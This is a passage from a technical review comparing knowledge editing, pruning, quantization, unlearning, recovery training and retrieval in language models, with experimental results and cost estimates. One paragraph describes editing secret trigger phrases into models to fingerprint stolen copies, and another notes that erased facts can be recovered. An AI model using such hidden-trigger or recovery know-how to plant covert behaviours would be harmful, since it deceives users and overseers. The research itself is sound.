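| LoRA, then pruning | 100 | 87 | 37 | 18 | 5 |
| Pruning, then LoRA | 100 | 95 | 74 | 68 | 34 |
| MEMIT, then pruning | 89 | 70 | 75 | 32 | 1 |
| Pruning, then MEMIT | 89 | 95 | 72 | 37 | 4 |
| *MMLU, no edits* | 62 | 61 | 52 | 37 | 23 |

Pruning harms edits more than it harms MMLU accuracy. At 45% sparsity, nearly two thirds of the LoRA edits fail if the model is pruned after editing, while MMLU accuracy drops by ten points. Part of this difference may come from the format, because MMLU is multiple choice and edits have to change the model's most probable tokens. But at 65% sparsity, where the model does no better than guessing on MMLU, fine-tuning can still install half of the new answers.

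For fine-tuning and LoRA, pruning first is clearly better. A likely reason is that an edit made after pruning can make up for some of the damage. Suppose a row of a matrix has weights 10 and 1, both inputs are 1, and a new fact requires the output to rise from 11 to 11.2:

- If the edit comes first, it adds 0.1 to each weight. Pruning then deletes the smaller weight and leaves an output of 10.1, which is 1.1 too low.
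- If pruning comes first, the row becomes 10 and 0. The edit has to add 0.6 to each weight to reach 11.2. The second round of pruning deletes the 0.6 and leaves 10.6, which is only 0.6 too low.

The results for MEMIT are less clear. At 25% sparsity its order sensitivity with Wanda is 0.24, the largest for any editor and pruning method at that level, and only 70% of edits succeed when editing comes first. MMLU accuracy is about 59% in both orders, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues use this pair to argue that general tests can't show whether two methods work together. But at 35% sparsity the success rates in the two orders are 85% and 86%, and in Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B the order sensitivity is at most 0.01. When the researchers edited Llama with MEMIT, pruned it with Wanda and then applied an unlearning method, 99.5% of the edits succeeded, which would be very surprising if only 70% had survived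 pruning. The 70% is therefore probably an anomaly. Fine-tuning supports their argument better. At 45% sparsity, its edits succeed 65% of the time in one order and 94% in the other, while MMLU accuracy is 52% in both.

The better order for editing and quantizing a model depends on the quantization method. With GPTQ at 4 bits, 79% of edits made by fine-tuning worked when editing came first and 44% when it came second. With AWQ, the rates were 95% and 99%.

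Unlearning is also harder on a compressed model. A method called RMU lowered Llama's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from 58% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the model had already been pruned to 45% sparsity with Wanda, RMU lowered accuracy only to 39%. Unlearning first and pruning afterwards gave 29%.

When all three steps are used, Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend compressing first, then unlearning, and editing last. Their own tests give this order mixed support. In the base version of Llama, this order preserved 99.2% of edits, but two orders that began with editing did slightly better. In the instruction-trained version, it preserved 86.7%, compared with 99.1% when editing came before unlearning.

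A test on newer models also found that pruning weakens edits. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) edited secret trigger phrases into models so that a developer could later recognise a stolen copy by its replies. In Qwen3.5-9B, 69.7% of the triggers installed with AlphaEdit worked at first. Deleting the smallest 30% of the weights reduced this to 35.3%, and deleting 40% reduced it to 7.7%, whereas 4-bit quantization reduced it only to 63.3%. With their own editor, 99.6% of the triggers worked at first, but only 17.0% did after 40% of the weights were deleted. Deleting the smallest weights is a cruder method than Wanda, so the whole model may have deteriorated along with the triggers. The paper also lists identical results for LoRA in two models, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.

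### If the dropped layer holds the edit

No published experiment seems to edit facts into a model, remove whole layers and then check the edits. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) covers both editing and pruning but treats them as separate tasks. An AI agent edited weights, pruned neurons and removed layers in a small maths model. The edits were meant to improve the notation in the model's answers and its labelling of emotions, not to change facts.

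ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so pruning that whole layer removes the edit completely. The result is identical to the unedited model with the same layer removed. Whether the old answer returns depends on whether the original model could still give it without that layer.

Pruning an edited model can probably often bring back its original answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, pruned weights inside the edited layer of three models and checked whether the original answer became more probable than the new one. They trained a single mask on thousands of ROME edits to find the weights that the edits depend on. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the edited matrix with this mask reversed 82% of edits it had not been trained on. In 77% of cases, the model's top answer was the same as before the edit. The old facts must therefore have survived the edit in some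 form. This agrees with the earlier finding that attackers can often recover answers that ROME has supposedly deleted.

Ordinary pruning of the same matrix had to remove much more. Deleting the smallest weights reversed 90% of edits at about 40% sparsity in GPT-2 XL and 50% in LLaMA-3.2-3B. Structured pruning of whole columns had to remove 90–100% of the matrix. The formula for a rank-one edit suggests why. For a key $k$, the edit adds

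$$u\,(v^\top k)=u\sum_i v_i k_i,$$

with one term for each neuron. Deleting a quarter of the neurons at random removes about a quarter of the sum and weakens the edit by the same share. Holmov and colleagues did find a nearly straight-line relationship between the share of columns removed and the share of edits reversed. Width pruning should therefore weaken an edit gradually, while dropping the edited layer removes it at once. Removing the entire matrix is almost the same as dropping the layer's MLP, which makes this the nearest thing to a direct test.

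MEMIT edited layers 4 to 8 in the Llama-3-8B experiments. If each of the five layers contributed equally, removing one would lose a fifth of the change. The loss could be larger, because the updates in later layers would receive different keys.

Layer dropping will often spare the edited layers, because ROME and MEMIT usually edit early or middle layers, while similarity scores tend to select deep ones for removal. But an edit can still fail if the layers that use it are removed. Holmov and colleagues found that in LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, much of the support for an edited answer comes from attention in layers 19 to 21. They believe edits work by drawing excessive attention to the new signal, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it. If so, removing some of those layers could disable an edit even though the edited weights remain in the model.

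Pruning first avoids both problems, since the editor works with the layers that remain, but settings chosen for the original model may no longer be right. Dropping a layer changes the keys in every later layer, so ROME and MEMIT need new estimates of their second-moment matrices, and the best layer to edit may have changed. MEND's editor network would need retraining.

### Do edits survive recovery training?

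Recovery training is a second threat to existing edits. Two studies have tested how well edits survive fine-tuning, both on unpruned models. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, first released in 2025, compared 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. Most of the training data consisted of common-sense questions unrelated to the edits. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits in percent:

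| Editor and model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |

The paper calls AlphaEdit's fall from 93% to 50% in Llama 2 after LoRA the largest, but full fine-tuning lowered the figure for the same edits to 24%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is vulnerable because it writes into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Changing those directions during fine-tuning barely raises the training loss, so nothing protects the edits.

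GPT-J is the main exception, since full fine-tuning left its edits almost untouched. MEMIT's edits in GPT-2 XL even improved by about three points. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gains to conflicts within a batch. One edit can suppress the answer another is meant to install, so the second may start to work if fine-tuning erases the first. They also found that edits weakened more after training on HotpotQA, whose questions require more factual knowledge. This matters for recovery training, which often uses broad text full of facts.

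The second study, *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025), compared edited facts with facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining. Four kinds of fine-tuning hardly affected the learned facts, but the model generally lost more of the edited ones. Right after a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for a learned fact, but it still lost the edited fact more easily.

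Wen and Zhang propose two reasons for this fragility. A model learns a fact in pretraining from many phrasings, while an edit typically uses only one. Learned facts are also probably spread over many layers, while an edit is concentrated in a few. Their results fit the second explanation. When they fine-tuned only five neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL, the model lost the most edits if those layers were centred on the edited one. When they fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th, the model kept edited facts just as well as learned ones. Facts edited with MALMEN, a successor to MEND, also survived about as well as pretrained ones in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning.

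Cheng and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this, but it may be an error. In Llama 2, 90.6% of AlphaEdit's edits reportedly worked after all layers were fine-tuned, but only 60.3% worked after just the unedited layers were. The 90.6% matches the paper's figure for GPT-2 XL and may have been reported for Llama 2 by mistake, since the paper's main results give 52–57% for Llama 2 after LoRA-style fine-tuning of all layers. Compared with that range, 60.3% means that freezing the edited layers helped slightly. Freezing may have helped less than in Wen and Zhang's tests because the layers next to the edit were still changing, and because this model held 1,000 edits instead of one.

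When fine-tuning erases an edited fact, the model often gives a third answer that is neither the original nor the edited one. For example, a ROME edit changed a model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and fine-tuning then made Intel the most probable answer. Holmov and colleagues, by contrast, usually recovered the original answer by pruning. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning leaves much of the edit in the weights, which still suppresses the old answer but no longer produces the new one. Developers who retrain an edited model therefore can't assume that losing the edit restores the old behaviour.

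Neither study used distillation, the most common form of large-scale recovery training. The choice of teacher should matter in distillation, because an unedited teacher would train the pruned model to give the old answers again, while an edited one would reinforce the new answers, but only where the training text involves them. Editing the model after both pruning and recovery training avoids this problem. A developer who keeps a list of the edits can test each one after any later training and reapply those that fail.

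## What does each method cost, and what are the alternatives?

Editing a fact takes seconds and doesn't change how much the model costs to run. Pruning is meant to make the model cheaper to run, but it requires computation up front, from a few minutes for a crude cut to training on trillions of tokens for a thorough repair. Instead of editing, a developer can store new facts outside the model and look them up. Alternatives to pruning include training a small model from scratch and storing the weights at lower precision.

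### What each method costs

*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* compares the speed of several editors. Plain fine-tuning took 0.36 seconds per edit, ROME 6.1, MEMIT 11.8 and AlphaEdit 13.9. The last three are slower largely because they run gradient descent to find a new value for each fact. After an edit by any of these methods, the model took 0.18 to 0.19 seconds to answer a question.

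UltraEdit skips that search. It needs one forward pass, one backward pass and one regression. Gu and colleagues found it more than seven times as fast as the best earlier editor, using less than a quarter of the GPU memory. They could edit a model with 7 billion weights on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone take up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. UltraEdit also needs no data beyond the new facts, whereas MEND's editor network must be trained first. For their zsRE tests, Gu and colleagues trained that network on the roughly 158,000 examples that they did not use as edits.

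| Method | Preparation | Time and memory | Data | Running cost afterwards | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT | Key statistics for each edited layer | 6 and 12 seconds per edit | Wikipedia text; new facts with their subjects | Unchanged | Written answers, rewordings, related facts, earlier edits, general abilities |
| MEND | Under a day of training on one GPU | About 0.1 seconds per edit | Practice edits; new facts | Unchanged | Same as ROME |
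| UltraEdit | None | Over 7 times as fast as the best earlier editor; 24 GB for a 7B model | New facts | Unchanged | Same as ROME |
| SparseGPT | None | Under 4.5 hours for a 175B model on one GPU | Calibration text | Usually unchanged | Written answers, maths, code, facts, refusals, other languages |
| Layer dropping, no repair | None | 9 minutes to 4 hours to choose layers in an 8B model | 64 calibration samples | 1.3 times as fast without 8 of 32 layers | Same as SparseGPT |
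| Structured pruning, LoRA repair | Pruning | About 3 hours for a 7B model | About 50,000 instruction examples | Lower | Same as SparseGPT |
| Structured pruning, large-scale distillation | Pruning; a trained teacher | 1 to 3 trillion training tokens | Very large text collections | Lower | Same as SparseGPT |

Testing a changed model can take longer than changing it. At 0.19 seconds per answer, 10,000 short test questions take about 32 minutes, or 160 times as long as one MEMIT edit. Running the questions in parallel would shorten this, but tests with long written answers and a judge model take much longer. Collecting corrections and testing them together therefore takes less time than testing after every edit.

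### When does pruning pay for itself?

Dropping 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B cuts it from 8.0 to 6.3 billion weights. Suppose a developer repairs the smaller model by distillation, with the original as the teacher. A common estimate is that a model performs 2 operations per weight to process a token (one multiplication and one addition) and 6 to train on it, because computing the gradients takes another 4. Each recovery token then costs 6 operations per student weight and 2 per teacher weight, while each token served to users saves 2 operations per deleted weight. If the teacher has $N_t$ weights and the student $N_s$, the number of tokens to serve for each recovery token is

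$$\frac{6N_s+2N_t}{2(N_t-N_s)}=\frac{37.7+16.1}{3.5}\approx 15,$$

with operations in billions. Both prompts and answers count as served tokens.

A repair with 328 million tokens, the longer of the two that Gromov and colleagues tried, would pay for itself after about 5 billion served tokens. With 1 trillion tokens, the low end for the models in *Ministral 3*, the same cut would take 15 trillion. The ratio also depends heavily on the size of the cut:

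| Layers removed, of 32 | Weights left | Served tokens needed per recovery token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 billion | 46 |
| 8 | 6.3 billion | 15 |
| 16 | 4.5 billion | 6 |

A small cut does less damage and may need fewer recovery tokens, but each of those tokens takes longer to pay back.

The teacher uses a larger share of the compute when the student is smaller. Mistral AI used its 24-billion-weight parent model as the teacher for all three Ministral sizes. By the same count, the teacher accounts for 36% of the operations when the student has 14 billion weights and 73% when it has 3 billion.

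This calculation leaves out several things:

- It ignores the part of attention's cost that grows with the length of the text.
- It treats the embedding table as if the model multiplied by it, when the model only looks up entries. Correcting this lowers the ratio from 15 to 14.
- It assumes that hardware is equally efficient in training and in use. The count predicts that the pruned model will run 1.28 times as fast, close to the 1.30 that Shrestha and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B.
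- It leaves out the search for layers, failed attempts and testing.
- It assumes that the pruned model's answers are as good and as short as the original's. A model that repeats itself until it reaches the token limit could use up the saving.

Pruning may also be worthwhile when it makes a model small enough to fit on a device, even if the device serves too few tokens for the savings in computation to justify it.

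### Looking facts up instead of editing them

Thede, Roth and colleagues compared editing with two general-purpose alternatives, retrieval and continual fine-tuning, in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025). They built a benchmark, WikiBigEdit, by turning real changes between Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024 into 506,035 questions with answers. Many of these changes add old facts that were missing from Wikidata, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor, so the benchmark tests filling gaps as well as replacing outdated answers.

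The retrieval system doesn't change the model's weights. It stores every question with its answer and represents the question as a vector. When a new question arrives, the system finds the two stored questions with the most similar vectors and places them, with their answers, before the new question.

For continual fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA update on each of eight successive batches of changes. A second version merges the weights after each batch, keeping 75% of the old value and 25% of the new one. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

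| Test | Original model | Retrieval | LoRA | LoRA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated question | 45.4 | 97.1 | 52.8 | 63.3 |
| Rewording | 43.3 | 84.3 | 47.2 | 58.3 |
| Rewording in the style of a character, such as a pirate | 37.7 | 72.6 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| Question combining two facts | 40.1 | 48.6 | 36.7 | 47.4 |
| Similar question about another fact | 45.0 | 54.1 | 37.7 | 55.7 |

In Thede and colleagues' tests, retrieval was nearly three times as accurate overall as the specialised editors on the updated questions. When they applied edits to Llama-2-7b one at a time, ROME, r-ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE matched retrieval for fewer than 500 edits, but within 10,000 its accuracy had fallen back to that of the unedited model. Applying the first 10,000 edits with MEMIT in a single batch prevented the collapse, but accuracy still ended below its starting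 point.

Retrieval's 97% score is not very informative, because the system has stored those exact questions with their answers. The reworded questions are a fairer test, and retrieval still scores much higher than the other methods on them. All the scores may be too high. Thede and colleagues list about 82% of the questions as unsolved by the original models, yet those models average 45% accuracy, so the measure probably gives credit for partly correct answers.

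Plain fine-tuning worked well for about the first 100,000 changes, after which its performance declined. It was also unstable, and lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on the updated questions from 49% to 29%. With merging, models learned more slowly but forgot little, and they outperformed plainly fine-tuned models after about 100,000 changes.

Retrieval has weaknesses too. It found both facts needed for a two-step question only about 10% of the time, probably because such questions don't name the connecting person or thing. Even when it found both, the models seldom combined them. Accuracy on rewordings of older facts also fell as the store filled with similar entries. The search and the longer prompts together roughly doubled the time for a forward pass.

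### Newer editors and a hybrid

WikiBigEdit's own tests did not include the newest editors. UltraEdit has since scored 69.0% on its updated questions and 63.6% on rewordings, after about 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gu and colleagues did not test retrieval, but Thede and colleagues' retrieval system scored 99.2% and 86.2% with the base version of the same model. StableEdit scored up to five points higher than UltraEdit on this data set, which would still leave it about 25 points behind retrieval on the updated questions. The comparison is rough because the model versions differ and because Gu and colleagues tested all the edits at the end, whereas the retrieval system was tested after each batch.

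The paper on selective knowledge suppression compares AlphaEdit with retrieval directly, though after only 1,000 zsRE edits. It also introduces LightEdit, a hybrid that combines retrieval with a change to the way the model chooses its answer. LightEdit works as follows:

1. It stores each new fact as text.
2. For each question, it retrieves the five most similar facts.
3. A small language model, trained on 1,000 examples, decides which of these are relevant. If none are, the original model answers as usual.
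4. Otherwise, LightEdit puts the relevant facts in the prompt and makes the old answer less likely.

The last step follows an earlier technique called contrastive decoding. It gives each candidate $x$ for the first token of the answer the score

$$\log p(x\mid C,q)-0.2\,\log p(x\mid s,r),$$

where $q$ is the question, $C$ contains the selected facts, and $s$ and $r$ are the subject and relation without the new fact. Suppose the old answer has a probability of 50% with the new fact in the prompt and 80% without it, while the new answer has 40% and 1%. Without the second term, the old answer would win. With it, the old answer's score corresponds to a weight of 0.52 and the new answer's to 1.00, so the new one wins.

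Raising the penalty factor from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered efficacy from 95.4% to 86.9%. This may be because the formula favours any token that was very unlikely without the new fact, including wrong ones.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, were:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 91.4 | 57.3 | 37.9 |
| Retrieval alone | 90.2 | 92.2 | 46.0 |
| LightEdit | 95.4 | 94.8 | 99.7 |

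Retrieval alone matched AlphaEdit on the edited questions and did far better on reworded ones. Its specificity was low partly because the model is prompted to use the retrieved facts "instead of the actual facts" even when they are irrelevant to the question. The relevance check fixes most of this problem. The check may work less well on unfamiliar data, because its training examples came from the same benchmarks as the tests. On UniEdit, a benchmark not used for training, LightEdit scored 83.3% on generalization and 92.4% on specificity.

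LightEdit takes essentially no time to add a fact, but answering takes about 10% longer than with AlphaEdit, or 0.018 seconds more per question. AlphaEdit takes 13.9 seconds per edit, so it saves time overall only after about 770 questions per edited fact. If retrieval instead doubled the answering time, as in Thede and colleagues' tests, it would save time after about 75. Editing could therefore take less total time than retrieval for a heavily used model with few corrections, if the edits work well enough.

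### Training a small model from scratch

The main alternative to pruning a large model is to train a small one from random weights. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared the two at 50% pruning. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens of web text, pruned it with several methods, and retrained each result on another 50 billion tokens. They then trained models of the same shapes from scratch, once on the 50 billion retraining tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight question-answering and reasoning tests:

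| What the pruning method removes | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Stream width and neurons (Minitron-width) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Heads and neurons (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Stream width and neurons (Sheared LLaMA) | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Two weights in every four (Wanda) | 66.7 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
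| Two weights in every four (SparseGPT) | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| Scattered weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| Scattered weights (SparseGPT) | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |

Pruned models beat models trained from scratch in every comparison that counts only the retraining tokens. When the scratch models also get the 200 billion pretraining tokens, they beat depth pruning by 1.8 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch can catch up with structured pruning but not with pruning that removes scattered weights. Their test errors imply an uncertainty of roughly 0.6 points for each difference between two averages, so several comparisons are too close to show which method is better.

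FLAP removes whole components and still leads by 1.4 points, so it seems to be an exception. But its shape may be hard to train, and someone training from scratch can choose a different one. A model trained from scratch with Minitron-width's shape is about the same size and scores 67.5%, higher than any of the four structurally pruned models.

Pruning a large model and training a small one directly can use the same number of tokens but different amounts of computation. At 6 operations per weight per token, training the 8-billion-weight parent, pruning it to 4.5 billion weights and retraining it takes about $1.1\times10^{22}$ operations. Training the 4.5-billion-weight model on all 250 billion tokens takes about $6.8\times10^{21}$, or 38% less. If the parent would be trained only to be pruned, training the small model directly takes less computation and gave slightly better results in these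 tests.

Most developers can instead download a parent that someone else has paid to train. They then need only the 50 billion retraining tokens, while matching the result from scratch takes five times as many. Public models have also trained on far more than 200 billion tokens (15 trillion for Llama 3), so they should be better starting points than the parent in this experiment. Ministral 3 also relied on an already trained parent, and its token counts leave out that parent's training.

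A pruned model's advantage over one trained from scratch shrinks the longer both are trained and the more of the model is removed. When Xu and colleagues kept only 2 of the 32 layers, the pruned model did no better than one trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens.

Xu and colleagues used ordinary next-token training, and they note that distillation might narrow or close the gap for structured pruning. A fair test would also use distillation on the models trained from scratch, since it doesn't require a pruned student. None of the eight tests requires a long written answer, so the results don't show which approach preserves the abilities that pruning damages most.

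### Storing the weights at lower precision

If memory is the main constraint, quantization is usually the first thing to try. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-3-8B takes up about 16.1 gigabytes. Dropping 8 layers reduces this to 12.6 gigabytes, while storing every weight at 4 bits reduces it to about 4.0, plus a little for scaling factors. A developer using only pruning would have to remove three quarters of the weights to reach 4.0 gigabytes.

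Without retraining, a cut that deep left Qwen3-14B close to guessing. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, does much less damage. In Men and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity only from 7.6 to 8.0. In Kolbeinsson and colleagues' tests, fine-tuned edits survived 4-bit quantization better than the removal of 45% of the weights. These experiments used different models and did not compare the methods at exactly equal memory, but in each case quantization did less harm and saved more memory.

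Unlike quantizing the weights, structured pruning reduces the number of operations. This helps most when a server processes long prompts or many requests at once, because arithmetic is then more likely to be the bottleneck than reading weights from memory. Developers can combine the two methods, but the damage from pruning remains, as it did when Men and colleagues removed layers from a quantized Llama-2-7B.
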